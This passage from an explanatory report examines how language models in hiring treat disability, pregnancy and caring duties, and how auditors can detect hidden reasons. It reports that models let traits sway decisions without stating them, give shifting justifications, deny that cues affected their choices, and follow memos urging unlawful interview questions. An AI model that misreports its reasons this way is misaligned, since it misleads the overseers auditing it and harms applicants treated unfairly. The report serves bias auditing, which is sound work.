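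*The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias* (Kamruzzaman and Kim, 2025) provides some evidence that language models do not ignore what candidates disclose about disability. The study presented five small models with three candidates who differed only in their answer to a question about disability: yes, no, or prefer not to say. All five models most often chose the candidate who answered no. In one explanation, Mistral-7B praised such a candidate because he had "built a career without needing accommodations". A model's stated reason may not be what changed its choice, but this one refers to the cost of accommodations, which the law requires employers to bear.

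### The effect of forcing a choice

Kamruzzaman and Kim's design probably exaggerates the penalty, because when candidates are otherwise identical, even a slight bias against disability can determine every choice. In real applications, other differences would usually matter more.

The order of the candidates can matter too. Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, found that all six of their models favoured whichever candidate came first when choosing between two equally qualified people. *Beyond the Name* (2026) reports that order and answer format alone made one group's selection rate appear to be 0.39 times another's. Wang and colleagues randomised the order, as did Kamruzzaman and Kim, which protects their averages from order effects.

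Bhargava and colleagues also tested whether models separate predictions from decisions, as they must to follow a rule against counting a predictive trait. In 697 scenarios, they asked which of two equally qualified people was likely to do better, and separately which of them should. Claude Sonnet 4.6 treated the two people equally an average of 55 percentage points more often when deciding than when predicting. GPT-5.5 treated them equally slightly less often when deciding than when predicting.

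Some models can therefore describe discrimination without recommending it. In the hiring scenarios, however, the average difference across models was zero. The hiring prompt told the models to select one candidate, so they could treat the two equally only by disobeying it. The scenarios covered race, gender, class and age, but not disability, pregnancy or caring duties.

### Caring duties assumed from gender

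A model can also assume that someone has caring duties when nobody has mentioned any. For *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) sent models 86,000 queries asking for advice on negotiating a job offer. The main experiment used four models and signalled gender only through names and pronouns. The candidates had the same experience and occupation, and the prompts contained no information about their families.

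Each model suggested a salary and ranked 25 terms that the candidate might negotiate. When the candidate was a woman, the odds of a higher ranking were 2.3 times as high for parental leave and 1.5 times as high for part-time or reduced hours. Company shares and help with relocation ranked higher for men. All four models also suggested higher salaries for men, by about $1,600 to $15,900.

The differences matched common beliefs about who provides care. Born and colleagues asked 500 US adults how strongly they associated each term with a caregiver or a breadwinner, and the models generally ranked the caregiver terms higher for women.

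This penalty is in advice rather than selection, so its effect depends on whether people follow the advice. A hiring test can also miss the assumption. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B were tested in both this experiment and Wang and colleagues' study. Both favoured women over equally qualified men when acting as recruiters, but as advisers they told women to ask for less money and give more priority to parental leave.

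*Gender Bias in LLMs* (2026) found a similar pattern in invented Czech custody cases. Four models usually gave a mother more time with the children than a father with the same problem, such as clinical depression.

### How little is known about newer models

Few experiments have tested how models released in 2026 treat pregnancy, caring or illness. The 2023 study by Veldanda and colleagues is still the most direct test of a pregnancy statement in a CV, but every commercial model in it is obsolete, so its results may not carry over to newer models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared 14 models released over three years and found that the direction of racial bias in hiring had reversed between generations.

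Research on illness is also thin, and much of it measures attitudes. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) calls disability bias in AI hiring "underexamined". *ABLEIST* (Phutane, Jung and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,820 hiring scenarios for harmful descriptions of disabled candidates, such as those that treat them as tokens. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses* (2025) found that newer and larger models showed about as much stigma towards mental illness as older ones, but it studied the models as therapists.

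Looking after an elderly parent has received even less attention. The trait is also stated openly in nearly all these experiments, so they would miss a penalty that works through proxies such as a change of career.

The best evidence about 2026 models concerns which interview questions they choose for job applicants. In *HireWatch*, Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt (2026) had 18 models choose 25 questions from a list of 200, of which 50 were unlawful under US federal law. Random selection would therefore give 25% unlawful questions on average. The unlawful questions covered subjects including pregnancy, children, childcare, disability and genetic information.

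When the prompt described only the job, unlawful questions made up no more than 7% of any model's choices on average. The researchers then added one of four memos, such as a company policy that required interviewers to assess personal matters or an insurer's demand for employees without existing health conditions. The policy memo raised the unlawful share from zero to 63% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 1.2% to 11.6% for human resources professionals. Under that memo, half of the models did worse than the professionals. Claude Opus 4.7 stayed close to zero throughout.

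Across the four memos, the models selected "What are your childcare arrangements?" 12.9% of the time, about as often as a random draw would include it and 2.6 times as often as they selected the question about how many children the applicant had. Nghiem and colleagues note that the most popular unlawful questions tended to sound relevant to the job. Asking about childcare gives the employer information that the law discourages it from having before it chooses, though asking is not the same as marking an applicant down for the answer.

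### Telling a model to disregard a trait

The simplest remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt. Veldanda and colleagues tried stating that the employer offers equal opportunities, and Nghiem and colleagues tried an instruction naming the relevant laws.

| Instruction | What the researchers measured | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-opportunity statement | Claude's gap in correct matches for pregnancy | 28 to 45 points | 2 to 5 points |
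| Equal-opportunity statement | Claude's gap in correct matches for a maternity break | 6 to 15 points | 2 to 14 points |
| List of relevant laws | Gemini 2.5 Pro's unlawful questions, average of four memos | 36.9% | 1.2% |
| List of relevant laws | Human professionals' unlawful questions, policy memo | 11.6% | 1.9% |

The statement removed most of Claude's pregnancy gap but reduced the maternity-break gap much less. For construction CVs, the maternity-break gap fell only from 15.2 to 14.3 points. This may be because a break is also two years without paid work, which a model may penalise without linking it to equal opportunities.

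The list of laws worked much better than instructions to jurors usually do. Adding the full legal text improved the results only slightly, which suggests that the models already contained the relevant knowledge and needed a prompt to apply it. A short, general reminder to follow employment law was weaker than the list. Under the policy memo, the reminder cut the typical model's share of unlawful questions by about 6 percentage points, compared with 11 for the list.

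However, a model can keep its questions lawful by avoiding certain sentences, which is easier than ignoring a fact. Instructions may work less well when the model has to judge applicants. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) tested four anti-bias prompts, from a short legal reminder to a detailed account of fair hiring. It describes such prompts as brittle once the task includes realistic details, such as an instruction to interview only the top 10% of candidates. It proposes editing the model's internal representation instead, which is a form of the erasure methods described earlier and has the same limits.

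Another option is to summarise the CVs first. When Veldanda and colleagues had each model summarise the CVs and then sort the summaries, only one significant gap in correct matches remained, for Claude and pregnant teachers. At least 80% of Claude's summaries still mentioned the pregnancy, so omitting the trait does not explain the result. The researchers suggest that a summary makes the relevant qualifications easier for the model to pick out.

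If a trait appears only on a separate form, the employer can withhold that form from the model. It should withhold everyone's form, because in Kamruzzaman and Kim's experiment the models were also less likely to choose people who declined to answer than people who said they had no disability. This would not help an applicant whose CV mentions an illness to explain a gap. The employer would have to edit the CV or instruct the model to ignore the explanation, and it could test either approach by running the same applications with and without the explanation.

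## Whether anyone can tell which reason a model acted on

Instructing a model to ignore caring duties, or forbidding employers by law to consider them, achieves little unless someone can find out when a model has considered them anyway. An auditor can change the trait and see whether the output changes, read what the model writes about its decision, or examine the model's internal computations.

### Changing only the trait

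A counterfactual test is an example of the first approach. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) bases such tests on the audits researchers use to study human employers.

The test works well for detecting a rule about a variable. If a score falls when an auditor switches the carer field from "no" to "yes", the model uses that field. But the test can miss a penalty that works through proxies.

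*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) therefore proposes neutralising the proxies as well and measuring how each decision changes. The auditor needs only query access to the model, not a causal diagram. But somebody has to list the proxies first, and the result can be hard to interpret. In the hiring example, removing the gap from an applicant's CV raises her score by 16.3 points. The audit cannot show that 12.3 of those points come from caring, because a model that deducted 16.3 points purely for rusty skills would give the same result.

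Finding a proxy in the data does not prove that the model uses it. In *Beyond the Name*, nine models identified applicants' ethnic or cultural background 76% of the time from anonymised CVs with identical language fields, using details such as hobbies and community work. Yet when the models scored the CVs for suitability, the scores of minority applicants and their Anglo counterparts differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100.

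Some traits are also hard to change on their own. *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026) notes that age is so closely tied to years of experience that changing one without the other makes a profile inconsistent. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, had this problem when they varied age by adding jobs from twenty years ago or compressing a career into three years. A language model checked the pairs of edited CVs and rejected all of them because experience had changed along with age. It rejected 167 of the 257 factors they tried to vary in CVs.

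Caring raises the same difficulty. An auditor who adds a two-year caring break to a CV has to delete two years of work or make the applicant two years older. The comparison CV should therefore contain an equally long break for another reason, as in Weisshaar's study of employers. This design can still miss a penalty, because a model may penalise both breaks equally. The model in the hiring example has no field for the reason behind a gap, so it would give 0.627 both to an applicant who cared for a parent and to one who travelled. A sentence about pregnancy is easier to add without changing the rest of a CV, but few applicants would write one, and a model might react to it because it is unusual.

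### Reading the model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a model rejects an applicant and writes that carers are unreliable, an auditor has good evidence of a breach. The harder problem is *unverbalised bias*, a factor that changes a model's decisions but does not appear in its written reasoning. Arcuschin and colleagues built an automated search for such factors:

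1. Sort the applications into ten groups and show three from each group to a language model. Without seeing any decisions, it proposes factors that might sway them and ways to edit each factor in or out.
2. Have a second model write two versions of each application, one with the factor and one without. A third model checks a sample of the pairs, and the factor survives only if at least 75% of them change little else.
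3. Ask the model under test to decide on the original applications. Drop any factor that it cites as a reason in more than 30% of its answers.
4. Ask it to decide on both versions, starting with 200 applications and doubling the number at each stage. Drop any factor that it cites in more than 30% of the pairs where the decision flipped.
5. Report the remaining factors that pass a significance test.

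McNemar's test, the significance test, uses only the flipped pairs. If a factor has no effect, about as many decisions should flip one way as the other. With 80 factors under test, about four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, so the researchers divide 0.05 by the number of factors, which gives a threshold of about 0.0006. If 100 pairs flip, a split of 61 to 39 passes the usual threshold, but the stricter one requires at least 68 to 32. Out of 1,000 applications, a 68 to 32 split would change the acceptance rate by 3.6 percentage points.

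Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models, all released in 2025, on three tasks. The models chose whom to interview from 1,336 applications for a software engineering job, and decided on 2,500 invented loan applications and 1,500 invented university applications. The search found 52 unverbalised biases, with an average effect of 3.4 points and a range of 1.5 to 6.0. Some of the larger ones were:

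| Task | Model | What raised the acceptance rate | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Claude Sonnet 4 | Being a woman | 5.1 points |
| Hiring | QwQ-32B | Speaking Spanish | 4.0 points |
| Loans | Claude Sonnet 4 | Belonging to an ethnic minority | 6.0 points |
| Loans | Gemma 3 27B | Writing formally | 4.4 points |
| Admissions | QwQ-32B | Being a woman | 6.0 points |
| Admissions | Gemma 3 12B | Having a minority-sounding name | 5.8 points |

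Every gender effect favoured women, and every racial or ethnic effect favoured minorities. The size of the smaller effects is uncertain, since the 95% confidence intervals for 17 of the 52 include zero.

A model can give a legitimate reason for a decision that also depended on another factor, as one pair of loan applications shows. The applicant was a janitor who reported an income of $156,564. When the application called him Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that the income looked inconsistent with his job, suspected fraud and rejected him. When it called him African American, the model described the same figure as a "strong income level" and approved the loan. Either explanation would look reasonable to someone who saw only that one.

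The search is fairly reliable at finding what it looks for. When Gemma 3 27B was given secret biases to follow, the search detected 34 out of 40. However, it can miss a factor that nobody proposes, and none of the 52 biases concerned pregnancy, caring or health. An auditor could add "a gap spent caring", since the method accepts suggested factors.

A model might also give its reason through a proxy, and Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that their check for mentions does not detect this. For example, a model might reject a carer and write that her two-year gap raises doubts about how current her skills are. It could write this whether it was penalising only outdated skills or expecting her to miss work.

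### Naming a trait in order to set it aside

A recruiter who excludes an applicant's caring duties as a reason, in Raz's sense, knows about them but does not count them in the decision. If a model's output mentions the duties and then dismisses them, the model at least appears to do the same. If the output never mentions them, the model may have missed them, given them no weight, or marked the applicant down for them without this showing in the output.

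Grok 4.1 Fast often named traits that other models left out. In one admissions test it discussed race in 67.5% of its answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1, and sometimes counted minority status in an applicant's favour. In loan decisions it sometimes described applicants' demographics as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". Arcuschin and colleagues count this dismissal as citing the trait, so their search would drop a model that calls a trait irrelevant and then acts on it.

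In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two groups of people to save and added a cue in favour of one group. Sometimes the model then chose that group significantly less often. When asked about these cases, the models identified the cue but denied that it had affected their choice 78% of the time. The choices were moral puzzles, not hiring decisions, but the denials show that a model's claim that a trait didn't affect its choice is weak evidence on its own.

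Asking a model what it relied on does not work much better. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven frontier models factual questions along with a user's suggested answer. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave that answer when it was suggested but in at most one of four attempts without the suggestion. Nine models disclosed influential suggestions only 1% to 31% of the time. GPT-5.5 disclosed 55% of them, but it also credited 23% of the suggestions that had made no difference.

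Training can improve these reports. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned four smaller models on correct disclosures, which raised the models' balanced accuracy to between 85% and 90% (the average of their accuracy on influential and on uninfluential suggestions, where guessing scores 50%). However, training only on user suggestions made reports about other kinds of information worse, so an employer would probably need to train on examples involving caring and pregnancy. Zhou and colleagues determined the correct disclosures by removing the information and checking whether the model's answer changed. This counterfactual test would miss proxies in the same way.

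A model's reasoning is sometimes unavailable to read. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) found that GPT-5 answered but withheld its reasoning on 99 of 100 prompts that pressed for it.

A model can also ignore information it should use. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) tested how models weigh information that another person reports. When the prompt did not describe the person, the models treated the report as worthless in 13% of sessions. When the prompt did describe the person, the rate depended on the description, not on the quality of the evidence. Similarly, a hiring model that avoids judging a carer's career break might also ignore a qualification she earned during it.

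The best evidence that a model excludes caring from its decisions would therefore combine the two tests. The model would mention the caring, say that it does not count, and make the same decisions when the CV leaves it out. Even then, the model could be penalising caring through a clue that appears in both versions of the CV.

### Changing the model instead of the CV

Karvonen and Marks edited the models themselves in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). They gave models real IT CVs, with the names varied to signal race and gender, and asked whether to interview each applicant. Every prompt included an instruction against bias. With little other context, four open models had interview rates for Black and white applicants that differed by less than 2 percentage points. Adding a description of Meta raised Mistral Small 24B's gap from 2 points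 to 11. Across all models and prompts, gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black and female applicants.

Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision on 63 CVs when the demographic signal changed, but its written reasoning did not mention race or gender in any of these cases.

The internal edit works on the list of numbers, v, that represents the text at each layer of the model:

1. Run the model on matched texts about two groups, such as men and women, and average the numbers for each group.
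2. Take the difference between the averages and rescale it to length 1. This gives a direction, u, along which the model represents the trait.
3. Find b, the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u.
4. When the model reads a CV, replace v at every layer and every word with v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u, where ⟨v, u⟩ is the text's position along u.

Every applicant then has the same position, b, on that direction, which makes the edit similar to averaging out.

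After the edit, the gaps were typically below 1 point and always below 2.5. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than half a point for two of the models, and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the other two.

The edit also tests whether a direction was contributing to the decisions, since neutralising it would then change who gets an interview. This test can detect proxies that nobody has listed, which editing CVs can't do. Karvonen and Marks found their directions using texts that stated or signalled race and gender openly, yet the edit also removed most of the racial gap that appeared when CVs mentioned an alumni group at a historically Black college. But the auditor needs access to the model's internal numbers, which employers who rent a commercial model don't have.

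Karvonen and Marks did not try the method on pregnancy or disability. Wang and colleagues did study disability. They switched one candidate's label to "disabled" in 1,770 pairs of CVs and calculated how far this moved the model's internal state towards choosing that candidate. They did not edit the model to see whether its decisions changed.

An auditor could easily write pairs of texts that differ only in whether the person is pregnant. It is an open question whether a direction found from plain statements of pregnancy would also detect it from a pattern of half-days and cancelled flights. The result for colleges is encouraging, but a college's name is a much stronger clue than a pattern like this.

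Caring would be harder to isolate because texts about carers also tend to mention time out of work. The direction would therefore mix caring with unemployment, and neutralising it could remove the legitimate 4-point deduction for rusty skills. The comparison texts would have to describe equally long breaks from work taken for other reasons. The auditor would also have to check that the edit did not hurt applicants for nursing or social care jobs, where experience of caring is a qualification.

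*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that internal signals affecting hiring rates differed between demographic groups even when the models' behaviour did not directly show a difference. This could be an early warning of a forbidden reason that has not yet affected any ranking, or the models may only encode the trait, which a rule about reasons allows.

### How courts infer a hidden reason

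Courts cannot observe an employer's reason directly, so they infer it from the circumstances. The US Supreme Court set out a method for doing this in *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973). A rejected applicant first shows that she was qualified and that the employer kept looking for someone else. The employer must then offer a lawful reason, and she can try to show that it is a pretext. Three common kinds of evidence are comparators (how the employer treated similar people), timing and shifting explanations.

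A comparator is someone in a similar position whom the employer treated better. In 2015 the Supreme Court revived the claim of Peggy Young, a UPS driver who could not lift heavy parcels while pregnant, because there was evidence that UPS had made allowances for many other drivers with similar limits. Real comparators are often scarce, and the two sides argue over whether they are similar enough. The main advantage of a counterfactual test over a court's usual evidence is that an auditor can create thousands of comparators for a model.

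When an employer changes its mind soon after learning something, such as by withdrawing an offer straight after a medical examination, the timing helps show its reason. An auditor could recreate this with a model by adding documents to an application one at a time and rescoring it after each. If the score falls when a leave record is added, that record is the likely cause.

Shifting explanations count against people because someone who gives a false reason is often hiding the real one. In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a jury may infer discrimination from the falsity of an employer's explanation. This inference is weaker for a language model, which may explain the same decision differently each time it runs, so one inconsistency is weak evidence. The janitor's explanations changed with the trait in one pair of matched applications. The same pattern across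 hundreds of matched applications would be much stronger evidence.

An individual applicant can use the same idea. Suppose the employer has to run her application 100 times with the mention of caring and 100 times without it, and the model accepts it 50 times with the mention and 70 times without. If the mention had no effect, a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 100 such comparisons. She doesn't need the strict threshold that Arcuschin and colleagues used, because she is testing one suspected factor rather than 80.

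Courts can also rule against a party that fails to produce evidence. Deliveroo lost a case in Bologna partly because it did not explain how its ranking worked. A similar rule for hiring models would give employers a reason to keep old versions and the data needed to test them.

### Matching the test to the rule

Written reasoning can reveal a breach of any rule if the model openly gives the trait as its ground, but silence or a disclaimer does not show that the model complied. The other tests suit different rules:

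| What the rule restricts | Test that could show a breach | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A variable | Inspect the inputs, or change the field and compare scores | Proxies |
| A causal path | Estimate the effect along each path and compare it with what the rule permits | Paths missing from the diagram |
| A use | Check which records reach the model, and search its steps for proxy use | Many weak signals that reveal the trait together |
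| A reason | Compare the scores with those of a model fitted as if the trait made no difference, or neutralise the trait inside the model and see whether decisions change | Carers missing from the records, or a trait the model represents in a more complex way |
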